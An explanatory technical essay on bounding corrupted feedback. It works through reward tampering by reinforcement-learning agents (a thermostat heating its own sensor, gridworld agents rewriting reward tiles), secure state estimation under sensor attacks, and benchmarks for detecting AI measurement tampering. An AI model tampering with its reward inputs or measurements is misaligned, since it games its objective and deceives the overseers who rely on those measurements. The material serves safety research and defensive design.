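# Bounding how far an AI system can corrupt its own reward or feedback

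## What a bound on corrupted feedback is, and what changes when the agent causes the corruption

Reinforcement learning is a way of building AI systems that learn from scores. The system, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that rates the result. Over many repetitions it shifts toward behaviour that brought more reward. The reward may come from a sensor, a piece of code or a person pressing a button, and any of these can go wrong. A designer who knows the limit on this error, called a bound, can often prove that the system will still behave acceptably. Control engineers prove similar results about machines with imperfect sensors, usually by assuming that the possible errors are set in advance. A learning agent can break this assumption, because some of its actions may change the score without changing what the score is supposed to measure.

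### Agents, rewards and the channel between them

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in a state x, which describes everything that bears on what happens next, and the agent picks an action u. The next state depends, perhaps partly by chance, on x and u alone. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions from what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to make the expected sum of these numbers as large as possible. (The letters x and u come from control engineering; papers on reinforcement learning mostly write s and a.)

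This model has only one reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) splits it into the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer had in mind, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. The same split applies to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, so the broader terms are true feedback and observed feedback. The feedback channel is everything between the event and the score used for learning. Corruption is any difference between true and observed feedback, whatever its cause. Dust on a sensor and a tired human grader both cause corruption. When the agent's own behaviour causes corruption, that behaviour is tampering. Regret measures the damage as the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy that knows the environment.

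Standard formulations of reinforcement learning assume that feedback is never corrupted. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption, and they expect it to fail in many important uses because the agent and the feedback mechanism are part of the same causally connected world. Their example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The ratings then no longer track what the user wanted before the assistant changed those wishes, even though nobody has hacked anything and the user may be reporting real satisfaction.

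### A thermostat, then a thermostat with a lamp

Take a controller that runs the heating in one room and should keep it at 20 degrees. A sensor on the wall reports the temperature. Write d for the error, meaning the reading minus the room's real temperature, and suppose the manufacturer is right that d never exceeds half a degree in either direction. A reading of 20 then means a room between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. The interval D = [−0.5, 0.5] is the admissible set, the set of errors that the guarantee allows for, and the guarantee has this form:

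*for every error d in the fixed set D, the property holds.*

A proof of such a statement is a certificate, and it applies only to errors in D. If a broken wire makes the sensor read 35 in a cold room, the error lies outside D and the certificate does not apply.

Control theory uses the same form for whole sequences of events. *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (Zhang, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2015) starts from a version in which the next state is a linear function of the present state, the control input and a disturbance w. The designer looks for a policy that keeps states and inputs within their limits for every sequence of disturbances drawn from a set W. In the common version of the problem, the designer knows W beforehand, and the controller's actions cannot enlarge it.

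Now suppose the controller can switch on a lamp beside the sensor. At full brightness, the lamp can warm the sensor by up to 5 degrees without changing the room's temperature. A fixed set of errors that covers this case has to run from −0.5 to 5.5 degrees, so a reading of 20 guarantees only that the room is between 14.5 and 20.5 degrees. The new certificate is as valid as the old one, but its range is so wide that it is nearly useless to anyone in the room.

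The fixed set is wasteful because it allows for the lamp even when the lamp is off. Let u be the brightness, from 0 to 1, and suppose that brightness u warms the sensor by something between 0 and 5u degrees. The admissible set is then D(u) = [−0.5, 0.5 + 5u], and with the lamp off the half-degree guarantee returns. In practice the state matters too. The sensor stays warm for a while after the lamp goes out, and a draught carries some of the heat away. The general form is therefore an action-dependent set D(x,u), and the guarantee becomes:

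*for every error d in D(x,u), where x is the state the system has reached and u the action it takes there, the property holds.*

This is harder to prove than it would be with a fixed set, because with D(x,u) the designer cannot list the possible errors before working out what they can do. Suppose the manufacturer's half-degree error bound holds only while the room stays between 10 and 30 degrees, and outside this range the sensor may be wrong by 8 degrees. To know that the error is small, the designer must know that the room stays in range. But the room's temperature depends on the heating, which depends on the readings, which depend on the errors. It would be circular to assume small errors to show that the room stays in range, and then use that result to show that the errors are small. In some problems, the designer can avoid this circularity with a contraction argument, which shows that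 each pass around the feedback loop shrinks the deviation.

### When the designer knows how decisions change the errors

Worst-case analysis can still work when the agent's actions change the set of possible errors. In robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, researchers look for the decision with the best worst case over a set of possible data, and some study sets that the decision itself changes. Bomze and Gabl (2022), in *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, mention investing in market research or more precise machines, both of which shrink the set of possible errors.

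*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) works through a small case in which a traveller wants the shortest route across a road network. Any road may turn out up to 50 per cent longer than the map shows, but a budget limits the lengthening across all roads to the equivalent of one road at full lengthening. A planner may strengthen one road beforehand, which cuts its maximum lengthening to 10 per cent. The shortest route on the map is 95 units long, but 127 in the worst case. Ordinary robust optimisation, which treats the set of possible road lengths as fixed, picks another route, whose worst case is 110.15. When the planner can also choose which road to strengthen, a third route is best, with a worst case of 108.1. The improvement is modest, but the problem can be stated precisely and solved because the planner knows exactly how strengthening a road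 changes the set. In the general version, the set is a polyhedron whose faces shift in proportion to the decision, and a matrix records how far each decision moves each face.

A decision can also affect uncertainty without changing the size or shape of the set. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Zhang and Feng, 2020) adds decisions that determine whether an uncertain quantity exists, and decisions that determine whether anyone observes its true value. For example, a second sensor introduces its own error only if someone installs it. If a technician then compares that sensor with a reference thermometer, the error stays the same, but the designer knows more about it.

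A change of variable turns some action-dependent sets into fixed ones. Zhang and Feng give the simplest example. If x is the decision and an error lies in [0,x], we can write the error as x times a new error that lies in [0,1], which doesn't depend on the decision.

The lamp fits this pattern. Its warming effect, between 0 and 5u degrees, equals 5u·t with t in [0,1]. Suppose the room must be at least 18 degrees whenever the sensor reads 20. The room's temperature is 20 − n − 5ut, where n is the sensor's own error of at most half a degree. In the worst case, n = 0.5 and t = 1, so the temperature is 19.5 − 5u. This is at least 18 exactly when u is at most 0.3, so the controller may run the lamp at up to 30 per cent brightness. The fixed set that covered every brightness could not give this answer, because it put the lowest possible room temperature at 14.5 degrees whatever the controller did.

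Zhang and colleagues extend the technique to control problems. They start from a fixed "primitive" set and let the designer stretch, rotate and shift it. The problem becomes convex, and so efficiently solvable, if the control policy is a linear function (plus a constant) of the points in the primitive set and the measure of the transformed set's size is suitably chosen. They test the method on the reserve capacity that a system can offer a power grid. The grid pays for this capacity, so the designer wants the set of disturbances to be large. The computation finishes within 0.3 seconds.

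An optimiser that chooses its own admissible set can leave out errors that still occur. Grid operators, for example, buy reserve power a day ahead to cover errors in the wind forecast. *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou, 2026) models a 29-node grid that resembles Britain's. Planned cuts to wind output shift the interval of errors that the reserve must cover, and the operator can shrink the interval by leaving part of the demand for reserve unmet, at a penalty of £5,000 per megawatt. This paper too rewrites the moving interval using a fixed variable in [0,1]. At one node with a lot of wind behind a congested line, the interval shrank to zero in 65 per cent of the hours, so the guarantee there covered only the case of no forecast error. The wind farms at that node would have to deal with any actual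 errors without outside reserve. An admissible set of this sort contains the errors someone has undertaken to cover, rather than all the errors that can occur, and only the penalty limits the difference.

### What it costs to compute

Most of these problems are harder to solve than the lamp example. The standard way to make a constraint hold for every error is to replace the worst case with a set of unknown multipliers, one for each face of the error set, and multiply each by the position of its face. If the decision moves the face, the formula contains a product of two unknowns. For a yes-or-no decision, the product is either the multiplier itself or zero, which a few linear inequalities can express. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve at realistic sizes; Nohadani and Sharma solved route problems on networks of up to 300 nodes. For a continuous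 decision, the product remains. Feng, Feng and Zhang (2020), in *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty*, note that their method then leads to a nonconvex problem, in which a solver can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

Nohadani and Sharma showed the difficulty by building 3-satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic, into the error set. Each logical clause becomes one uncertain quantity, the decision raises that quantity's lower limit, and the worst case reaches its target only if the decision satisfies every clause. They classed the general problem as NP-complete, a label for problems with no known method that solves every instance quickly. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, have since drawn a finer map. For one-stage problems whose error set is a polyhedron it looks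 like this:

| Error set | Continuous decisions | Whole-number decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | solvable in polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision-dependent, all quantities within limits | complete for the existential theory of the reals | NP-complete |
| Decision-dependent, no limits | complete for the existential theory of the reals | undecidable |

A problem complete for the existential theory of the reals is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is at least as hard as any problem in NP. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance. Action dependence moves the problems in the left-hand column into a harder class. Those in the right-hand column were already hard and stay in the same class, as long as the quantities have limits. These are worst-case results and don't apply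 to problems with helpful structure, like the lamp.

A fixed set that covers every decision avoids the computation but gives a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker depends on the shapes of the sets for the individual decisions. Feng and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no decisions, where one combination allows a broad polygon of errors and another allows only a line segment. They add that, in general, no decision's set is guaranteed to contain all the others. A fixed set may therefore have to include more errors than any one decision could cause.

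### Two things the theory takes for granted

All of this assumes that the designer knows how decisions map to errors. Nohadani and Sharma suggest estimating that map from data or from the context of the application. Even plain forecast intervals need checking. Those in the grid model should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes, but on new data they contained between 90.5 and 97.3 per cent, depending on the node. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) treats a related problem, using sets of probability distributions instead of sets of errors, and describes designing sets of the right size with provable guarantees as an open challenge. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) offers one answer. It gathers all the models that fit past data well and chooses the decision with the best worst case among them. The collection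 contains the true model with high probability, and it shrinks as more data is added.

That works for a shop that sets prices, because the shop can count its sales. The thermostat's designer cannot tell a warm room from a warm sensor using the sensor's records alone, so learning what the lamp does requires a second thermometer that the lamp doesn't heat. When the only record of outcomes comes through a channel that may be corrupted, more data of the same kind may not help. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) summarises a 2017 theorem showing that agents in this position cannot, in general, perform well unless they get richer data about the channel.

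The road network example also leaves out motive. The traveller there is trying to minimise real travelling time, so uncertainty hurts the planner, who will give something up to reduce it. An agent that maximises observed reward can instead benefit from uncertainty.

Suppose the thermostat loses one point for each degree between the reading and 20, plus a penalty for energy use. The room is at 15 degrees. The energy penalty is 2 points for heating the room to 20 and 0.1 for running the lamp at full brightness. Ignoring the half-degree error, assume the lamp adds exactly 5 degrees to the reading. Heating and the lamp both bring the reading to 20, so the observed reward is −2 for heating and −0.1 for the lamp. But the lamp leaves the room at 15 degrees, so the true reward is −2 for heating and −5.1 for the lamp. An agent that maximises observed reward switches on the lamp, and its regret is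 3.1 points at every step.

A line of algebra shows where the loss comes from. Let a be the action with the highest observed reward and b the action with the highest true reward r, and let e be the error in the reward that goes with each. Since the agent prefers a, r(a) + e(a) is at least r(b) + e(b), and so

r(b) − r(a) ≤ e(a) − e(b).

If every error lies between −c and c, the loss per step is at most 2c. For the half-degree sensor that is one point, which the designer can accept. Only errors that favour some actions over others cause harm, because an error that raises every action's score equally does not change their ranking. The lamp lets the agent choose a harmful error. An agent that maximises the reading will search for the actions with the largest errors in its favour, so the designer cannot expect typical errors here.

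In Everitt and colleagues' causal account of the incentive, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. The agent need not be malicious. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally states an extreme case, in which one action fixes every future reward at a set value. Under an assumption of the paper, taking that action beats every course of action without tampering.

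### Altering the reward function or altering its inputs

An agent can tamper with the feedback channel at the reward function or at its input. The implemented reward function, as Everitt and colleagues call it, is typically a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number. Reward-function tampering changes that program, its output or the process that trains it. Input tampering changes only the information the program receives. The thermostat's lamp is an example of input tampering. If the controller could instead change the target temperature from 20 to 15, that would be reward-function tampering.

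They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles store the value of a diamond and the value of a rock, and stepping on a tile flips the stored value between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and delivers rocks along with diamonds. In the other version, certain tiles add a fake diamond to the agent's view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. They also cite sequences of moves in some versions of Super Mario that let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could use to set its own score. For the input side, they give a hypothetical example in which a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear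 to have arrived, and stops driving.

The sensor beside the lamp reports its own temperature correctly, and its reading is wrong only as a measure of the room's temperature. This makes input tampering hard to define. Everitt and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a picture held in front of a camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define input tampering by how the input relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, and somebody has to specify those features. They also distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly designed reward function. For example, a thermostat scored only on the hour could let the room go cold in between without touching the sensor or the program.

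A bound on corrupted feedback depends heavily on whether the agent tampers with the reward function's input or with the function itself. Input tampering cannot push the reward outside the function's range, so the thermostat's score cannot rise above zero however the controller uses the lamp. An agent that rewrites the function can raise that maximum. A reward function that considers the whole history of actions can withhold reward from a controller that has used the lamp, but this defence fails once the agent has replaced the function. Input tampering also deprives the agent of information when it relies on the same sensor as the reward function. A controller that heats its only thermometer can no longer tell how warm the room is, but one with a separate thermometer doesn't have this problem.

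## Estimating a machine's state when some of its sensors are compromised

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of engineering that keeps a machine working after a part breaks. A passive design uses one fixed controller that meets its requirements under every fault on a predetermined list. For example, a thermostat might always use the median of three thermometers, which would let it keep working without detecting that one had broken. An active design detects faults, identifies the failed part and reconfigures the controller around it. An active thermostat would identify the broken thermometer and stop using it.

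Either design can fail against an attacker, who can pick a fault that is missing from the passive design's list or one that the active design will misdiagnose. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) points out that some classical fault-detection filters assume prior knowledge of a fault's statistics or its course over time, and an attacker's faults need not fit those assumptions. Research on secure state estimation drops them. The task is to work out a machine's true state from its sensor readings when an attacker may have falsified some of them in any way.

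### The model

At step k the machine's state x(k) is a list of n numbers, and its p sensors give a list of readings y(k). The model is

*x(k+1) = Ax(k)*

*y(k) = Cx(k) + a(k).*

The matrix A turns each state into the next one, and C turns a state into the readings that clean sensors would give. The vector a(k) is the attack, with one entry per sensor, which is zero if the attacker doesn't attack that sensor. Control inputs don't appear because the designer knows them and can subtract their effect. The attacker picks a fixed set of at most s sensors and may add any number to each of their readings at any step. The designer knows s but not which sensors are in the set.

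Without a limit of this kind, the problem cannot be solved. Readings over τ steps give pτ equations, but there are n + pτ unknowns: the n numbers in the state and the pτ entries of the attack. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), notes that adding sensors or waiting longer does not help, because each new reading brings a new unknown. The designer needs to know that most entries of the attack are zero.

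A system is observable if clean readings over enough steps determine its state. For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position and velocity. A position sensor makes the cart observable, since two readings in a row also determine the velocity. A velocity sensor alone does not, because its readings can't determine where the cart started.

A system is *s-sparse observable* if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors. In symbols, the pair (A, C′) is observable for every C′ formed by deleting the rows of s sensors from C. A cart with three position sensors is 2-sparse observable. A cart with two position sensors and eight velocity sensors is only 1-sparse observable, because removing both position sensors leaves the position unknown.

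### Why correcting s attacks takes 2s spare sensors

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that noiseless readings determine the state despite s attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. The proof is short. Write O for the matrix that turns a starting state into the whole sequence of clean readings. Suppose two different states x and x′, with attacks E and E′, lead to the same readings:

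*Ox + E = Ox′ + E′, so O(x − x′) = E′ − E.*

Each attack touches at most s sensors, so the right-hand side is nonzero for at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors give identical readings for x and x′, so the system is not observable from them alone. A 2s-sparse observable system therefore has no such pair of states.

The converse shows how to attack a system that fails the condition. Suppose that after removing some set of 2s sensors, the others cannot distinguish state x from state x′. An attacker who controls half of the removed sensors while the machine is in state x can produce exactly the same readings as an attacker who controls the other half while it is in state x′. No algorithm can tell these two situations apart, however much computing power it has.

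The number of sensors alone does not determine how many attacks a system can tolerate. If the two position sensors on the cart with ten sensors disagree by two metres, one of them is false, but the eight velocity sensors cannot be used to tell which, so the cart cannot tolerate even one attacked sensor. No system can tolerate attacks on half its sensors. If s is at least p/2, then removing 2s sensors removes all of them, and a machine without sensors is not observable.

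Detecting an attack requires only s-sparse observability, a weaker condition than correcting it requires. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates both conditions to error-correcting codes. A code can detect s errors if any two valid messages differ in more than s places, and can correct them if any two differ in more than 2s.

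### Five thermometers

Suppose p thermometers measure the temperature of one room. Any one of them would be enough, so the system stays observable until the last one has gone, and the condition becomes p ≥ 2s + 1. An earlier version of the same work, by Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, treats this case of a single quantity. (For rewards, there is a matching condition that calls for more than 2q sources of information when q of them may be corrupt.)

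Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and two of its five thermometers are corrupted, so the readings are 20, 20, 20, 25 and 25. If the room were at 25 degrees, three thermometers would be wrong, but at most two can be, so the room must be at 20. Larger errors wouldn't help the attacker, because false readings of −40 and 500 would lead to the same answer.

If two of four thermometers are corrupted and the readings are 20, 20, 25 and 25, they fit a room at 20 and a room at 25 equally well. If the attacker instead made the corrupted thermometers read 25 and 31, only 20 would appear twice, which would reveal the true temperature. But a guarantee must also hold when the attacker makes the corrupted readings match.

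With five thermometers, three of them corrupted, the readings might be 20, 20, 25, 25 and 25. If the designer has allowed for three false readings, either temperature could be correct. If the designer has allowed for only two, the calculation returns 25 degrees. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, but the result doesn't show that. The readings still disagree, so something is clearly wrong, but an attacker who controlled all five thermometers could make them agree.

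### What noise does to the guarantee

Real thermometers disagree slightly even without an attack, so the designer can no longer test for exact agreement. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) gives a test with an explicit error bound for noise that has a known maximum. Suppose there are five thermometers, and noise shifts each reading by at most 0.5 degrees. The test compares each reading with the average of all five. If any reading is more than √5 × 0.5, or about 1.12 degrees, from the average, there is an attack. If none is, and at least one thermometer is clean, the average is within about 1.62 degrees of the room's temperature, because the clean thermometer is within 0.5 degrees of the room's temperature and within 1.12 degrees of the average. An attacker can still hide small errors in the noise, but the largest error they can cause in the average without being detected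 is proportional to the maximum noise.

Mishra and colleagues study Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and has no maximum. Their method takes each group of p − s sensors in turn and runs a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine noisy readings with a model of how the state changes. It then checks, over a long window, whether the gaps between predicted and actual readings are as small as noise alone would make them. The first group that passes supplies the estimate.

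That group may still contain attacked sensors, but it also contains at least p − 2s clean ones, which are enough to determine the state. An attack that pulled the estimate far from the truth would therefore create large gaps at these clean sensors. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared error is below or arbitrarily close to the error the designer would have with clean readings from only the least informative group of p − s sensors. For example, a designer with five thermometers, two of which may be under attack, gets about the accuracy that clean readings from the least informative three would give, or better.

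No method can guarantee more, because an attacker can make s sensors read zero. Even a designer who knew which sensors these were would then have only the others to use. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot predict future noise.

### When the attacker also controls actuators

Actuators, such as motors, valves and heaters, carry out a controller's commands. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider an attacker who can replace the commands to up to r actuators and the readings of up to s sensors. The designer then doesn't know all the inputs and so cannot subtract their effect. The state is recoverable, perhaps with a delay, if and only if the system is *(2r, 2s)-sparse strongly observable*. This means that after any 2s sensors are removed, the remaining readings still determine the state, even if the commands to any 2r actuators are unknown.

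The limit of one half applies to sensors but not to actuators. In some systems, the attacker can control every actuator and still not hide the state. For example, if a clean majority of thermometers measures the room directly, its temperature can be estimated regardless of what the heater has been doing.

In other systems, one compromised actuator can hide the state even when all the sensors work correctly. Suppose the cart has position sensors that take a reading once a second, and an attacker controls the motor. If the cart is moving at velocity v, the attacker applies a constant acceleration of −2v for one second. The cart slows down, turns round and is back where it started at the next reading, now moving at −v. By reversing the acceleration every second, the attacker keeps the readings constant while the cart moves back and forth. Control theorists call motion that an input can hide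 in this way the system's zero dynamics, and Ballotta and colleagues cite a 2013 result that attacks confined to the zero dynamics are undetectable.

### The cost of the search

With five thermometers, there are only ten groups of three to check. With 50 sensors, ten of which may be under attack, there are about 10 billion groups of 40. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case. Even checking whether a system is 2s-sparse observable means going through the sets of 2s sensors one by one, although a designer can do this before the machine starts running.

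One way to avoid the search is to look for the attack whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, instead of the one with the fewest nonzero entries. This relaxation is convex and quick to solve, but its solution is guaranteed to be correct only if the matrices meet certain conditions. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) gives examples where it produced incorrect results.

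Shoukry and colleagues still solve the problem exactly, but they search the possible sets of attacked sensors more efficiently. A logic solver proposes a set of attacked sensors, and a second program checks whether the remaining readings are consistent with each other. If they aren't, the second program returns a group of sensors that cannot all be clean, and the logic solver excludes every proposal that treats them all as clean. Smaller groups exclude more proposals. For example, three sensors have eight combinations of clean and attacked. Learning that at least one of the three is under attack excludes only one combination, while learning that sensor 3 is under attack excludes four. They report that the method ran about ten times faster than alternative methods in simulations. The problem is still NP-hard, so some cases will remain slow.

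According to Ballotta and colleagues, the theory is well established for estimates computed from a stored batch of readings. Methods for nonlinear systems and methods that update the estimate from the current reading alone are still under development. Even attacks that never change can be hard to handle online. If a room's temperature is constant and a thermometer has a constant offset, the designer cannot separate the two using that thermometer's readings alone, and again has to rely on most of the other thermometers being clean.

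### Why a limit on the number of sensors can be reasonable

The half-degree thermostat's error was limited in size. In this theory, an error can be any size, but at most s sensors can have one. The admissible set is still fixed in advance because s does not depend on what the machine does.

Such a limit is plausible for an outside attacker, who has to do some work to reach each sensor. Shoukry and colleagues list three routes: malicious software on the processor that handles the readings, altered data packets on the network, and physical interference with the sensor or its surroundings. They cite earlier experiments in which some of them used physical interference to falsify the wheel-speed readings of a car's anti-lock brakes without opening the device. Attackers also have limited resources, and sensors in a power grid or a water network may be many kilometres apart. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues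 treat the set of attacked sensors as constant because taking over another sensor is slow compared with how fast the machine's state changes.

These arguments support a limit on the number of break-ins more than a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked industrial control systems, could corrupt every measurement that passed through a device once it had enough privileges there. If three of the five thermometers send their readings through the same device, one break-in can corrupt all three, and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer should therefore count how many separate components an attacker has to break into, and choose s based on that count.

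### When the controller can reach the sensors

The 2s theorem allows for an attacker who knows everything about the machine and chooses the worst possible errors. It therefore also covers a controller that corrupts its own sensors, provided that the controller can never corrupt more than s of them. If the lamp from the earlier example can warm only two of five thermometers, the median is correct whatever the controller does with the lamp.

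The difficulty in using the theorem is finding s. Let s(x,u) be the number of sensors that action u corrupts when the machine is in state x. The designer needs an s that s(x,u) never exceeds, for any action the controller can take in any state it can reach. If the calculation combines readings from several steps, s must count every sensor the controller corrupts at any time during those steps. For an outside attacker, s reflects how difficult the sensors are to break into. For a controller that can reach its own sensors, s depends on which actions it chooses, and the actions that corrupt the most sensors may earn it more reward.

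In the earlier example, the thermostat lost 2 points for heating the room from 15 to 20 degrees and 0.1 points for getting the same reading with the lamp. Suppose it now has five thermometers, each with its own lamp, and is scored on their median. Warming two thermometers wastes energy, because the median stays at 15. Warming three moves the median to 20 and loses only 0.3 points, so a thermostat that maximises observed reward still leaves the room cold. Using the median triples the penalty for corruption, but it would take 41 thermometers before the 21 lamps needed for a majority lost the thermostat more points (2.1) than heating the room.

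That calculation assumes one lamp per thermometer. If a single lamp warms them all, or if all the readings pass through a file that the controller can edit, then one easy action corrupts every sensor, and adding sensors makes no difference. The errors will also tend to agree, since they have the same cause. Redundancy protects the designer only when the controller can't reach the sensors, or when corrupting each one takes a separate and difficult action.

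If the controller corrupts some sensors and misses others, their conflicting readings may still expose the tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early set of experiments on this idea for language models. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system's manipulation of several measurements to make a result look good when it isn't. In one example, two cameras monitor a diamond. If an AI system hacks only one camera, the footage from the two plainly doesn't match.

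"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four datasets of texts, each paired with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In one dataset, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, and then a "robber" and a "protector" take actions in code. Three measurements check the hardness of the hardest object in the vault, the shine of the shiniest, and the vault's printed description. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. The other datasets contain stories about an AI system with a profit target and an auditor who makes three checks, texts edited under a list of conditions, and programs with five to ten test cases each.

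Every dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detector may learn from the measurements in both parts, but it never gets the true answers for the untrusted part. It must separate real successes from fake ones among examples where every measurement is positive. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

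Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text, expecting that this would require it to represent what had really happened. In their most promising method, they then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagreed. They hoped this classifier would also recognise tampering that had falsified every measurement.

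This method gave the best results on the stories, though they were far from perfect, and clearly beat simple baselines on the diamonds and the edited texts. On the programs, no method beat the simplest baselines. A likely reason is that mixed test results are not evidence of tampering. Two clean thermometers in one room should agree, but a program with an ordinary mistake can easily pass some tests and fail others. The language models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and had trouble predicting the test results.

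These detectors have no guarantee like the 2s theorem, which covers every attack on at most s sensors. Their scores measure performance on one collection of examples. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into the datasets themselves, so no system was trying to evade the detector. They expected detection to be harder with a system in training, because training would discourage behaviour that left visible evidence. The data would then contain many complete deceptions and few of the half-successful attempts that the detector learns from. They suggested having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment and collecting its failures.

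## Steering by a camera whose error is bounded only near familiar conditions

The theorems about attacked sensors fix the number of false readings in advance, but when a car steers by a camera, the size of the sensor error depends on where the car drives. The program that works out the car's position learned from example images. It is accurate near the places where engineers took those images and may be badly wrong elsewhere. A mistake can send the car off course into less familiar surroundings, where the next mistake may be larger.

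The admissible set therefore depends on the actions taken, as it does for the thermostat sensor that is accurate only while the room stays between 10 and 30 degrees. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved that a suitably designed controller can still keep the car near familiar states, and so keep the error small. As far as they knew, this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

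### Error grows with distance, and distance with error

The car's next state is a known linear function of its present state, the control input and a disturbance. The controller doesn't observe the state x directly. It receives an image z = q(x), where q stands for everything that turns a place on the road into pixels, and nobody has a formula for q. A learned perception map p turns the image back into a position. If Cx is the true position, then

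*p(z) = Cx + e,*

so the camera and the map together act as a position sensor with error e.

Engineers train the map on images from known states, where its error is at most R₀. Dean and colleagues assume that within a distance r of any training state, the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance. This gives a limit on the error:

*error ≤ R₀ + S × (distance from the training data).*

To estimate S, the designer collects more images at closely spaced states around each training state, takes the steepest change in error observed, and adds a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin shrinks as the samples get denser, but it also depends on how smooth the error is, which the designer has to assume.

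The distance from the training data depends in turn on the error. A wrong position leads to a wrong steering command, which moves the car. Since the car and the controller are both linear, the effect of the errors simply adds to the path that the car would have taken with perfect perception:

*distance ≤ d₀ + G × (largest error).*

In this formula, d₀ is how far the car would stray from the training data if its perception were perfect. G is the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that errors of size 1 or less can cause over a whole run. The designer's choice of route and controller affects both.

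Putting the second inequality into the first gives error ≤ R₀ + S·d₀ + S·G × (largest error). If S·G is less than 1, this rearranges to

*error ≤ (R₀ + S·d₀) / (1 − S·G).*

(The formula printed in the paper lacks the S in front of d₀, but the steps of its proof lead to the version above.)

Suppose the error is at most 0.1 plus half the distance, and the distance is at most 0.2 plus the error. If we start with no error, the distance is at most 0.2, so the error can be as large as 0.2. The distance can then be as large as 0.4, and the error 0.3. Further passes around the loop give errors of 0.35 and 0.375, approaching the 0.4 given by the formula. The loop is a contraction because each pass adds half as much to the error as the one before.

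The argument is not circular because the car's present state depends only on earlier errors. If every error so far has been at most 0.4, the car is at most 0.6 from the training data, and at that distance the next error is also at most 0.4. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

The slope limit S must hold out to a distance of at least 0.6, or the argument breaks down before it reaches its conclusion. The theorem therefore has a stricter condition than S·G < 1:

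*G ≤ (1 − d₀/r) / (S + R₀/r).*

With r = 0.6, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so the controller in the example just qualifies. If the engineers had checked the slope only out to 0.5, the limit on G would be about 0.86 and the controller would not qualify, even though its loop still contracts.

### When the loop does not contract

If the distance grows by twice the error (G = 2), the combined inequality becomes error ≤ 0.2 + error. Every error satisfies this, so it gives no finite bound. Each pass around the loop adds another 0.2.

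The car may stay on the road even without a bound, but Dean and colleagues show that, for one class of systems, no weaker condition would be enough to guarantee one. Once the sensitivity reaches 1/S, they can construct an error that stays within the slope limit and still prevents the system from settling at its target. Their example is a simple model of a moving object with a standard controller, designed without considering how the camera's error varies.

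A designer can't make G arbitrarily small. A controller that barely reacts to the camera is insensitive to its errors but also follows the route badly, and physical limits on control and sensing further restrict the choice of controller. Dean and colleagues add their condition as a constraint on the usual search for a good controller. The search is convex once the designer fixes a target for the error, so a computer can solve it for a range of targets and pick the best.

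They tested the method in simulation, with a white circle moving on a black background and with dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The driving task used two perception maps, a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a method that matched each new image to a database of about 200 images from known positions. Over 200 runs for each setting, controllers that met the condition stayed in a bounded region around the training data, while standard controllers drove the vehicle away from it until perception failed. The image-matching method may break the smoothness assumption when it fails to find a match, but the robust controller appeared to avoid places where this would happen. The simulated vehicle followed a simple linear model, so the tests give little evidence about how a real car would handle.
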